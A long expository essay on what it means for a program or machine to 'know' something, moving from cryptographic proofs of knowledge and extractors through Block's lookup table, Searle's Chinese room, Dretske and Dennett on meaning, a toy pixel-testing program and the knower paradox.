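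This argument assumes that the verifier picks challenges at random. A dishonest verifier might choose the challenge after looking at the commitment, in the hope of learning more. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2014) quotes, deals with such verifiers by imagining a prover with a time machine. The prover guesses the challenge, and if the guess is wrong, goes back and tries again. With eleven challenges this takes about eleven attempts on average. The verifier remembers only the successful one and can't tell it from a conversation with Alice. Any trick for learning the secret from Alice would therefore work equally well on someone who doesn't have it, which is absurd. (With an enormous number of possible challenges the guessing would take too long, so for the usual form of the Schnorr protocol the argument covers only verifiers who choose at random.)

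Both arguments use rewinding, as Feige and colleagues noticed. The cryptographer rewinds the prover to show that it knows the secret, and rewinds the verifier to show that it learns nothing.

For a smart card, rewinding is a practical danger. Suppose a thief can cut the power at the right moment and make the card restart with the same random exponent. The thief sends the challenges 3 and 8, receives 4 and 6, and calculates the secret, 7. The same attack works if the card's random number generator gets stuck. So whether the protocol keeps the secret depends on what the verifier can physically do to the prover.

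The definition gives the extractor much more help than a real tester has, but nobody has to extract the secret when Alice logs in. The verifier sees her pass and relies on the theorem that the secret could be extracted from anyone who can pass often enough. Her passing is only statistical evidence that she can. Feige and colleagues call a single success "circumstantial evidence" that the prover's success rate is more than negligible, and no number of conversations would prove it.

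### Does the knowledge belong to the prover?

Alice's program never printed 7, and the extractor printed it only after doing some arithmetic of its own. So perhaps the extractor knows the secret and Alice's program doesn't, or the two know it only together.

The extractor starts with only public information about the secret, and the same extractor must serve for every prover. It outputs 7 when run on Alice but fails to find the secret when run on Bob, so the difference must come from Alice. In this respect, the extractor is like the friend who helps the paralysed woman open the safe by reading out digits.

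In other cases the extractor has to calculate the secret from the machine's replies. Feige and colleagues consider a prover who claims to know the factors of a number and demonstrates it by taking square roots. Suppose the number is 8051. Given the remainder of any perfect square divided by 8051, the machine returns a number whose square leaves that remainder. A questioner secretly picks 90 and squares it to get 8100, which leaves a remainder of 49. The questioner sends 49, and the machine replies with 7, whose square is also 49. Since 8051 is 90² − 7², its factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, or 83 and 97. If the machine replies with 90 instead, the questioner learns nothing and tries another number.

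So the machine counts as knowing the factors, although nothing in its replies looks like a factor. Feige and colleagues accept that a prover in this sense may not be "aware" of what it knows, for example when the secret is in a part of the program's code that the program itself can't reach. That seems acceptable for a notion meant to apply to smart cards. But it makes "knows" mean something close to "would give away under the right questioning", which people don't usually mean by it.

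Another difficulty is that Bellare and Goldreich count each question to the prover as one step, however long the prover takes to answer. A machine could store only the public value 13 and, at every login, count along the powers of 2 until it reaches 13, find that the exponent is 7, and then follow the protocol. The extractor would get 7 from this machine as easily as from Alice's. With a realistic public value, the counting would take longer than the age of the universe, but by their definition an imaginary machine fast enough to do it would also know the secret.

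Feige and colleagues avoided such cases by considering only provers that run in polynomial time. They thought that an infinitely powerful prover knows everything about its inputs by definition. Bellare and Goldreich disagreed and deliberately put no limit on the prover. Either choice works for logging in, because the verifier only has to keep out people who can't produce the secret, and it doesn't matter how the others get it. But the definition doesn't distinguish a machine that already had the factors of a number from one that worked them out when asked.

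Sources also disagree about what the extractor may look at. The MIT notes let it observe the prover's internal state. A memory stick that nobody has read might then count as knowing the combination stored on it, since an extractor could copy the file. Bellare and Goldreich give the extractor only the public input and the prover's answers, because they want to capture only the knowledge that the conversation demonstrates. Their definition doesn't credit the memory stick with knowledge, because the stick convinces nobody of anything. It also doesn't credit a woman who knows the combination but refuses to take part, so it is a good definition of having proved that one knows something but a poor definition of knowing it.

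Alice might not have the secret in any form that she could write down. In Bellare and Goldreich's *Proving Computational Ability*, she owns a piece of hardware with the secret built into its circuits. The hardware inverts a function that is easy to compute but that nobody else can invert. She can identify herself by solving inversion problems that the verifier picks. Bellare and Goldreich define an ability extractor, which uses the prover to solve new problems of the same kind instead of outputting a string. They show that a proof of knowledge is a special case of a proof of ability, with only one problem to solve and the witness as its solution. This explains knowing a string in terms of knowing how to do something, whereas intellectualists such as Stanley and Williamson explain knowing how in terms of knowing that.

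### A secret split between two machines

Suppose Alice doesn't trust any single machine with her secret, the number 7. She stores 3 on one machine and 4 on another, then deletes the 7. The machines can still log in together. The first picks the random exponent 2 and the second picks 3.

| | First machine (holds 3) | Second machine (holds 4) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 2^2 = 4 | 2^3 = 8 | 4 × 8 = 32, which leaves 9 |
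| Response to challenge 3 | 2 + 3 × 3 = 11, which leaves 0 | 3 + 3 × 4 = 15, which leaves 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Response to challenge 8 | 2 + 8 × 3 = 26, which leaves 4 | 3 + 8 × 4 = 35, which leaves 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The verifier sees only the combined column, which is the same as before, so an extractor that rewinds both machines still gets (6 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 7. If it rewinds only the first machine and uses that machine's responses, it gets (4 − 0)/(8 − 3) = 3. From the second machine's responses, it gets 4.

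By the definition, the pair knows the secret, but neither machine knows it alone. With realistic numbers, the 3 alone would not help in finding the 7. This result follows because Bellare and Goldreich treat a prover as a function that assigns a reply, or a probability for each possible reply, to every conversation so far. The function is the same whether one machine, two machines or a committee produces the replies.

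This result is not especially strange. If two bank officers each know half the combination of a safe, they can open it together, and people would probably say that the bank knows the combination, though no one person does. But having a secret is different from being able to get hold of it. If the two machines belong to companies that would never share their numbers, they can keep logging in for years without anyone being able to write down 7. The extractor succeeds only because the definition lets it rewind both machines at once, without either company's permission.

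The same feature limits what the verifier can conclude. Suppose Bob sits at the keyboard with Alice on the telephone. He passes on each challenge, and she tells him what to reply. The verifier is right to accept, because the secret can be extracted from whatever is producing the replies. But the verifier may wrongly believe that Bob knows it. The replies can't rule this out, however the verifier analyzes them. The verifier also needs evidence about who is part of the prover, such as knowing that Bob's room has no telephone.

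### Extractors that nobody has seen

Rewinding requires at least one challenge after the prover's first message. Some protocols consist of a single message, so the extractor has no challenge to change. For these protocols, cryptographers sometimes assume that an extractor exists.

A well-known example is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which Ivan Damgård proposed in 1991. In the small number system above, the verifier picks a secret number, say 4, and publishes 2^4 = 16. The prover has to send two numbers, where the second is the first to the power of 4. A prover who doesn't know the 4 can still do this by choosing an exponent, say 7, and sending 2^7 = 13 and 16^7 = 18. The verifier confirms that 13^4 = 18.

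When the numbers are large, the only feasible way to produce such a pair seems to be this one or a variation on it. The assumption is that no other feasible way exists. More precisely, for every efficient program that produces these pairs, there is another efficient program that, given the same inputs and random choices, also outputs the exponent. In this sense, any program that succeeds "knows" its exponent.

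In the Schnorr protocol, it is a theorem that passing requires the secret, and anyone can run the extractor. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which says that success requires the exponent, is a conjecture about all possible programs, including ones nobody has thought of. The main evidence for it is that researchers have not found another method. That is respectable evidence, and cryptography relies on the same kind elsewhere, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard either. But if factoring were easy, someone could show it by publishing the factors of a large enough challenge number. To refute the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, a critic would have to produce a program and then show that no extractor for it exists.

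The knowledge-of-exponent assumption also allows a different extractor for each program. Bellare and Goldreich considered a similar change to their own definition and decided that it would make little sense in practice. A prover may contain private data, and an extractor made for that prover could contain the same data, so it could print the secret without extracting anything. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption partly avoids this problem because a program may choose a new exponent on every run, and a fixed list of answers would not cover them all.

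The assumption is less convincing when the prover gets outside help. Suppose a stranger gives Alice a scrambled program that chooses its own exponents and outputs correct pairs. She runs it and sends the output to the verifier. If the scrambling is good enough, neither she nor any efficient program given the same materials could find the exponents. She then passes the test without knowing them, so the assumption is false for provers who may receive such programs.

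### A forged proof about quantum circuits

Even when an extractor exists, it extracts whatever makes the verifier accept, which may not be what the verifier's designers intended. In March 2026, Google researchers announced that they had designed unusually efficient quantum circuits for breaking elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits, which would have helped attackers. The proof let others check the company's estimates without seeing the circuits. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, describes this as a compromise that would let defenders plan. He did not expect the proofs to survive the year. Elliptic curve circuits are built from the same basic parts as other circuits, so keeping them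 secret meant keeping other circuits secret too.

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to show it had a much better circuit on every measure. It had no such circuit, and *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company's researchers had exploited several bugs in Google's prover code. An extractor run on the forged proof would presumably have recovered the input that triggered the bugs. In that sense, Trail of Bits proved that it knew this input, but not that it knew how to build a better quantum circuit. Google has since fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims.

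## A lookup table and a rule-follower that give the right answers

Trail of Bits passed Google's check without the circuit that a valid proof requires, and Google responded by repairing its code. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle had earlier described systems that no such repair would catch. Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, and Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Each system would answer any question as well as a person does, but Block and Searle argued that their systems would still lack the intelligence or understanding that good answers normally show.

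### Block's table

Both arguments bear on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block began by improving the test. One problem with it is that human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking what else came to mind, and Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered defining intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to whatever anyone might say. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all. Like the functional test, this definition counts people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid as intelligent, since they still have the capacity.

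Block then described a machine that meets the definition. Its programmers list every sentence a questioner could type first and write one sensible reply to each. For each reply, they list everything the questioner could type next and write replies to that, continuing until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the answers consistent, they imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores all this as a branching tree. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the stored reply. Block thought such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

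His argument runs as follows.

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then every possible machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine is possible and has the capacity.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. One might object that people write every program, so by Block's reasoning no program's intelligence would be its own. Block replied that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, which it would then use in situations nobody had foreseen. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at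 once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. He seems to be playing brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other.

The example doesn't depend on copying. Block added that a table machine formed by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because it only matches sentences and prints what comes next. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. But it is hard to see what could be wrong with the behaviour if the table contains what Aunt Bertha would have said at every turn.

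### How large the table would be

Block cited an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour-long test takes 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations.

The tree is smaller than a list of all these conversations, because it needs only one reply to each thing the questioner might say. But each new question still multiplies the number of stored replies by 10^15.

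| Questions the machine can answer | Replies it must store | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | about 300 million years of writing, at ten seconds a reply |
| 2 | 10^30 | 20 tonnes of carbon, at one atom per reply |
| 4 | 10^60 | more atoms than the solar system contains (about 10^57) |
| 6 | 10^90 | more atoms than the observable universe contains (about 10^80) |
| 50 | 10^750 | |

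So the machine would run out of space in the universe at the sixth question. Block suggested that the programmers could save space by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words. If this reduced the possible questions at each turn to a million, the machine would get as far as the fourteenth question.

Block's main answer was that size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a definition. If somebody defines life in a way that implies paper clips are alive, the definition is wrong, and an imaginary machine can refute a definition of intelligence in the same way. He was right about that. But a person who administers a test usually wants evidence, and for that purpose the size of the table matters a great deal. No machine that fits in a building can have a separate reply ready for every long conversation. If it does well on fifty unpredictable questions, it must be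 working out many of its replies from a much smaller store. (It may still be using crude shortcuts, as BERT did.)

Someone could try to save the definition by requiring the machine to avoid this explosive growth. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had said that the task of intelligence is to avert such an explosion, and Dennett urged Block to adopt an amendment of this kind. Block pointed out that the amendment concedes his main conclusion, because it makes intelligence depend on how a system arrives at its replies. He also doubted that it would be enough, since a computer might avoid the explosion by calculating the movements of every particle in a person's body to predict what the person would type. Block thought that this computer would not be thinking either, though he admitted that he had only sketched a case for this.

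If the functional test of knowledge requires that the information explain the program's success, then right answers alone are not enough to pass it. The lookup table is then hard to judge, but it doesn't refute the test.

### What the table knows

Block denied that his machine is intelligent, but he did not discuss whether it knows any facts. An unintelligent system might know some. For example, the app that answers from a file of capital cities seems to know what the capitals are.

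Suppose the questioner mentions that her sister is called Ada, and ten minutes later asks the machine for her sister's name. It answers correctly because her remark sent it down a branch where the stored reply to that question is "Ada". If a tester moved the machine to the same point in the branch for "Ruth", it would answer "Ruth". So the machine's place in the tree records the sister's name, and the answer depends on that place.

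The machine's programmers have written "Berlin" in a vast number of separate places. If a tester changes the reply to "What is the capital of Germany?" to "Bonn", the machine will still answer "Berlin" when someone asks which city is Germany's capital. In the app, one edit to the file would change both answers, because the app uses the same stored fact for many questions. The machine has only the answers, like a student who gets full marks by memorising the answers to every possible exam.

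### Searle's room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he did not. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

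Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and he is handing back answers. After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument is:

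1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program by following its rules by hand.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's, because the rulebook can contain any program, however sophisticated. Block objected to one crude way of producing answers and thought other symbol-manipulating systems could be intelligent.

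Searle denied that the program understands the stories, even slightly. He also denied that it has intentionality, the property beliefs and desires have of being about something, and that it literally knows anything. He thought people speak metaphorically when they say that an automatic door knows when to open, because they treat their tools as extensions of their own purposes. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines of a kind, and he left open whether something built from different materials could think too. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

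Searle is right, under the functional test, that the man in the room doesn't know what the Chinese stories say, because he can't use anything in them. If someone asks him in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he has no idea that there was a customer. If someone tells him in Chinese that the building is on fire, he will hand back a sensible reply but won't leave. The disagreement is about whether anything else in the room knows what the stories say.

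### The system, the robot and other minds

Researchers at Berkeley told Searle that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

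Even if the man who memorises the rules doesn't understand Chinese, something inside him might. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a chess program run by an interpreter, a second program that reads the chess program's instructions and carries them out. Those instructions are data for the interpreter but not for the chess program. Conversely, the chess program keeps track of the queen, while the interpreter makes no use of the fact that some of the data it handles stands for a queen. The man is like the interpreter, so his ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether the program he is running understands it.

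Searle had a better answer. He asked what reason there was, besides its right answers, to think the larger system understands, when the question was whether right answers are enough. He added that a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and puts something out, so by the same reasoning we might have to say that it understands. The comparison is unfair, because people can learn what happened in a restaurant from the system's answers but not from a stomach. But he was right that the Berkeley reply only blocks his argument and doesn't show that the system understands anything.

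A group at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle answered that this concedes his point, because it adds something besides a program. He also thought it didn't help, because the man could sit inside the robot, receive extra symbols from the camera and send out symbols that moved the legs, all without knowing where the symbols came from or what they did. He again inferred the robot's ignorance from the man's. But the robot could go to the kitchen when someone asked for a hamburger and come back with one, and this would not be an accident even if the man didn't know it had happened.

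Others at Yale asked how Searle knew that other people understand Chinese, if not from their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we find out who has it. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines understanding as behaviour, but behaviour is still good evidence of understanding. Searle agreed that if a robot acted like a person over a wide enough range, we could not resist attributing a mind to it until we learned how it worked.

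He thought we would learn that the robot merely simulates a mind. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A computer that simulates a clerk looking for the factors of 8051 will print 83 and 97, which are the real factors. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, so the comparison with rain doesn't settle the question.

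### Information that works through its meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that computers lack something essential, and tried to say what it is. His example in *Machines and the mental* (1985) was a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, so in one sense the state means that marijuana is near, as smoke means fire. This state makes the tail wag, but Dretske denied that the dog thinks there is marijuana in the luggage. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, quotes his reason: "it isn't this content that wags the tail". Dretske thought that when he himself smelled marijuana and wagged a finger, the meaning of his brain state did help to explain the movement.

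*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives an everyday example of information causing something. A friend has arranged to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The knocks make the person inside believe that she has arrived, and they also frighten away a fly. Any knocks of the same loudness would have frightened the fly, but only this pattern carries the information that the friend is there. So Dretske says that the information causes the belief but not the fly's departure. He defines knowledge as belief caused by information in this way. Someone who would have believed the friend was there after hearing any knock does not know that she is, even when the belief is true.

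An electronic lock that opens only to that pattern of knocks also responds to the feature that carries the information. But it doesn't meet Dretske's stricter requirement, because the pattern's meaning affected only the engineer, who knew who knocks that way and wired the lock to open to it. No fact about callers ever changed how the lock responds to a knock. Dretske contrasted this sort of case with the way people learn about doorbells. They hear bells ring when somebody is at the door, and as a result they start going to the door when a bell rings. The connection between bells and visitors, which gives the ringing its meaning, has changed how they respond to the ringing.

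Beckermann objected that a dog can learn in the same way. Suppose Hasso's owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen, and Hasso learns to run there. By Dretske's standard, the bell's meaning now explains why Hasso runs, although Dretske had said that this kind of explanation separates people from dogs. Suppose also that the owner later starts ringing the bell only when it rains. The bell would now mean rain, but Hasso would still run to the kitchen and might be surprised to find his bowl empty. So the bell's current meaning has no influence on him. He responds to the meaning he has come to associate with it, and Beckermann thought the same was true of people.

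Both objections seem right, and the second suggests how to improve the account. Hasso runs because of what the bell meant while he was learning. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske says that an internal state represents something if it came to control behaviour because it indicated that thing. This allows for mistakes. When the bell rings for rain, Hasso is mistaken because his internal state still represents food.

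The revised account does not exclude machines. Imagine two spam filters that both move any message containing "lottery" to the junk folder. A programmer wrote this rule into the first, while the second learned it from thousands of messages that its user had marked as junk. The connection between the word and junk mail helps explain why the second filter treats the word as it does, but in the first filter's case that connection influenced only the programmer. If an employee of a lottery company used both filters, the first would keep hiding her colleagues' messages, while the second would stop after enough corrections.

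### Borrowed and original meaning

The words in an encyclopedia are about thousands of things, but only because people wrote them and read them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to the original intentionality that a thinker's own thoughts are supposed to have without getting it from anyone else. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, held that computers do not even add, because they only push around electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, and the numbers have no relevance for the computer. Dietrich, in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, disagreed, arguing that a correct account of computation has to attribute content too.

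To test whether a meaning is borrowed, we can ask whether the users could change it by agreement. A shepherd and a banker can use the same adding machine and take its "4" to mean four sheep or four coins, and nothing in the machine favours either reading.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argued that no thinker has meaning of any deeper kind than a drinks machine does. His example is an American machine with a device that accepts quarters. Accepting a metal slug is a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. If someone ships the device to Panama, it will also accept the quarter-balboa, which for many years had the same size, weight and metal as the American coin. If the local drinks company chose the device because it detects quarter-balboas, then accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is an error. If the device arrived in Panama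 by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing in particular. The device is the same inside in all these cases, and the meaning of its state depends on what somebody selected it to do.

Most of Dennett's opponents would accept this about a drinks machine, but he thought it was equally true of people. He asked readers to imagine hibernating until 2401 inside a robot they have designed to find energy, avoid danger and keep them alive. The robot has to make its own decisions for centuries, long after anyone who could correct it has died. If being designed to serve the sleeper makes the robot's goals borrowed, then ours may be borrowed too, since natural selection shaped our brains to serve survival and reproduction.

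Many philosophers draw a more positive conclusion from examples like these. They hold that learning or natural selection can give a state a function, such as detecting food, and that this function determines what the state is about. Such accounts are called teleosemantic. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that some people apply the label to Dretske's account. On a teleosemantic account, training can give a program's states meaning that doesn't come from its users. The fact that people chose the purpose of the training is no objection, because the police dog's handlers also chose the purpose of its training.

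If meaning depends on history, as this account holds, then a perfect duplicate of Hasso that formed by chance this morning would run to the kitchen without representing food. Some philosophers accept this awkward consequence, while others see it as a reason to look for meaning in what a system does now and what would correct it.

### Whether the program literally knows

It is coherent to say that a program knows something. "The filter knows that this sender is blocked" implies things that can turn out to be false. Even Searle, who thought such remarks were metaphors, understood them well enough to say when people make them.

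A stricter standard than usefulness can separate the metaphors from the rest. Cummins proposed three conditions that a system must at least meet to know or believe something. It must contain a representation of the thing, it must be able to use the representation as a premise in reasoning, and evidence must be able to bear on it. He applied them to a chess program with the instruction to bring its queen out early. The program acts as if it believed this was a good idea, but it only executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. It doesn't know or believe the rule. It does represent where the pieces are, and it can reason from that. An automatic door fails these conditions, and so does Block's machine with its scattered copies of "Berlin", so it is reasonable to call their knowledge metaphorical. (The thermostat fails as well, whatever McCarthy would say.)

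Consider a program that runs a warehouse and has a record that a certain box is on shelf 12. It uses the record to send a robot for the box, to show a clerk where the box is, and to work out whether the next delivery will fit. If the robot's camera shows that the shelf is empty, the program changes the record. Suppose the staff agree to read "12" as "13". The robot will still go to shelf 12, and the program will still correct its record according to what is there. Unlike the shepherd and the banker, the staff can't give the record a new meaning just by agreeing on one.

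In a thin sense, this program literally knows where the box is. We mean the same thing as when we say that a clerk knows it: the program has the right location, can use it for several purposes and would revise it if the box moved. This sense doesn't require the program to understand what a box is or to be aware of anything. Searle could accept every fact about the warehouse and still deny that the program knows where the box is, because he reserved the word for systems with minds. His objection matters to someone asking whether the program has a mind, but not to someone asking only whether the box will arrive on time.

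## A three-line program that tests a pixel

The warehouse program could use its record for several purposes and correct it when the box moved. In April 2021, Resch considered the opposite case, a program that does almost nothing, and asked what it lacked. He posted it to the Everything List, an online discussion group.

Digital images usually store the colour of each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The program tests the first of them:

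if (pixel.red > 128) then { } else { }

Between each pair of brackets, where the instructions for that case would go, Resch wrote only a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. In the first comment, he wrote that the program now "knows" the red value is greater than 128, and in the second, that it knows the value is 128 or less. In his second version, the program also does something different in each case. In his third, it enters one of two stored states. Resch asked whether any of these programs knows the answer to its own test, and whether a program that knows something is also conscious of it.

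### The empty branch

Suppose the red value is 200. The computer compares 200 with 128, goes to the first branch, which is empty, and continues with the code after the last bracket. If the value were 100, it would go to the second branch and then continue from the same place.

While the computer is in the first branch, the program has what Cummins calls control-implicit information. His example is a system that diagnoses faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. Its memory holds no record that the power supply is working, but the system has that information when it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, because it could not have reached that instruction otherwise. Similarly, because a processor keeps track of which instruction comes next, someone who knew Resch's code and could see that the processor was in the first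 branch could tell that the red value was above 128 without looking at the pixel.

This information disappears at the last bracket, where the two routes meet. The number 200 is still in memory, but it was there before the test too. (The software that translates code for the processor will often notice that both branches are empty and leave the comparison out. In that case, the program that runs never tests the pixel at all.)

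The first version fails the functional test because it has no task to succeed at. If a programmer added an instruction to print "bright" to the first branch, the program would print it at the right times. But that instruction would be the only part of the program that uses the information, so adding it would do more than remove an obstacle.

The diagnostic system uses its control-implicit information to interpret capacitor readings, which would be worthless without power, but it can't use that information for anything else. It can't tell a technician whether the power supply is working. If somebody unplugs the power cable by accident after the first check, the system will still diagnose a capacitor fault, because it has no record of the power supply that it could correct.

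### A branch that acts

Imagine that Resch's second version sorts tomatoes. A camera photographs each one, and if the red value of a certain pixel is above 128, the program opens a gate to the crate for ripe tomatoes. If a tester changes that value from 200 to 100, the gate stays shut, but changing the green value has no effect. So the program uses the red value and passes the functional test for this one task.

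It is less clear that the program knows anything about tomatoes. A red value above 128 indicates a ripe tomato only under a certain lamp and for certain varieties. Cummins calls information that depends on the surroundings like this domain-implicit. He gives the example of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". Anyone who follows them from the right starting point will arrive, but nobody could work out from the directions alone where the house is. If the neighbour parks somewhere else, the same directions may lead to the wrong place. Likewise, under a brighter lamp, the program will send green tomatoes to the ripe crate.

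The program also doesn't know the rule it follows. It only carries out an instruction, like the chess program that brings its queen out early. A system could instead store a rule in memory as data, such as a repairer's rule to check the plug when an appliance won't start. Cummins would say that this system knows what to do. The system could also revise the rule.

### A branch that stores something

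The third version stores a value, such as "ripe" or "unripe". To see what this adds, suppose the camera replaces the pixel with one from the next picture as soon as the program finishes.

| Version | What it has during the branch | What is left after the next picture |
|---|---|---|
| Empty branch | its position in the program | nothing |
| Branch that acts | its position, and a gate that is opening | an open gate |
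| Branch that stores a state | its position, and the word "ripe" | the word "ripe" |

The stored word can remain after the evidence for it is gone. Other parts of the program could use it to count the ripe tomatoes, stop the belt when the crate is full or answer a worker's question. But the code Resch posted has no such parts. Nothing reads the stored word, so it is no more useful than the memory stick in the drawer.

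None of the three versions knows much, but perhaps twenty lines would be enough for a program to know something in the thin sense that the warehouse program does. Such a program could store the result, let several routines read it, and change it if a second camera gave a different result.

### Replies from the list

John Clark, a member of the list, thought that people can judge whether something is conscious only by its behaviour. In a later thread, *A new theory of consciousness*, Clark (2023) proposed the Turing test as the way to find out whether something has a high state of knowledge, and the pixel program would fail that test at the first question.

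Another member, Terren Suydam, objected that some patients are awake but unable to move during surgery, and describe it afterwards. Clark answered that their descriptions are also behaviour. That is true, but the patients were aware before they described anything, so behaviour is at most evidence of awareness. Clark did not really dispute this. He was confident that anything that behaves intelligently is conscious, but much less confident that something that does nothing is unconscious.

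His main argument for the link came from evolution. He argued that natural selection can favour intelligent behaviour but can't act on consciousness directly, yet it produced conscious people, so consciousness must come automatically with intelligence. One could reply that consciousness may help animals behave intelligently, in which case selection could favour it. Brent Meeker replied instead that consciousness might be a by-product only of the path evolution happened to take. Blood colour is a similar by-product. Human blood is red because the iron compound that carries oxygen in it is red, while octopuses use a copper compound and have blue blood.

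Meeker also denied that knowing something implies being conscious of it. "Conscious thoughts are fleeting," he wrote. "Knowledge is in memory." He knows how to ride a bicycle and does it without thinking about it. The same is true of facts, since most people know their mother's first name all day but rarely think of it. This seems right, so even a clear case of knowledge in a program would not answer Resch's second question.

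Bruno Marchal set a much stricter standard than the others. He defined knowledge as true belief, and held that a believer must be able to refer to itself. When asked whether a machine could believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without this ability, he answered "Not really". His model of a believer is a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can prove theorems about its own proofs. By this standard, the pixel program believes nothing. Marchal doubted that a Tesla has the required ability but credited every human baby with it, though babies would lack it if it meant proving theorems. A baby who crawls to the cupboard where the biscuits are seems to know where they are, even if it cannot refer to itself.

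### The knower paradox

Marchal added that a machine of the kind he described cannot define its own knowledge. A paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960 shows where the trouble lies. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes it as a purified form of the puzzle about a surprise examination. For a machine, the paradox concerns the following sentence, D:

D: The machine knows that D is false.

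*Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) sets out the three assumptions that together led Kaplan and Montague to a contradiction. The first is that if the machine knows that D is false, then D is false. The second is that the machine knows the first assumption. The third is that if the first assumption implies that D is false, and the machine knows that assumption, then it knows that D is false.

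1. Suppose D is true. Then the machine knows that D is false, so by the first assumption D is false. So D can't be true.
2. This argument relied only on the first assumption and on what D says. The machine knows the first assumption, so by the third assumption it also knows the conclusion, that D is false.
3. But that is exactly what D says. So D is true after all.

Forbidding sentences to mention themselves is hard because logicians can give every sentence a number in a language with a modest amount of arithmetic. If the language also has a formula for "the machine knows sentence number n", they can construct a sentence equivalent to D. The pixel program avoids this problem only because it has no language.

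De Vos and colleagues report little agreement about what to give up, except that nearly everyone wants to keep the principle that what is known is true. One option is to give up the second assumption. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructs an idealised machine that knows only truths and knows exactly which program it is, but doesn't know that it knows only truths. Earlier work by the logicians Reinhardt and Carlson had found the reverse trade-off, in which a machine knows that whatever it knows is true and that it is some program, but can't know which one.

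These results leave an outside observer considerable freedom to define what a machine knows. If the machine deals only with sentences of arithmetic, the observer can say that it knows a sentence when it can prove the sentence and the sentence is true. The machine's language can define "provable" but not "true". The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent language of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. The observer uses a richer language. Since the machine's language can't express the observer's "knows", D isn't among the sentences the machine might know.

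The observer can even know something that the machine can't. Anyone who accepts that the machine knows only truths can follow step 1 and conclude that D is false. If the machine knew this, D would be true, but the observer can know it without contradiction because D is only about the machine's knowledge.

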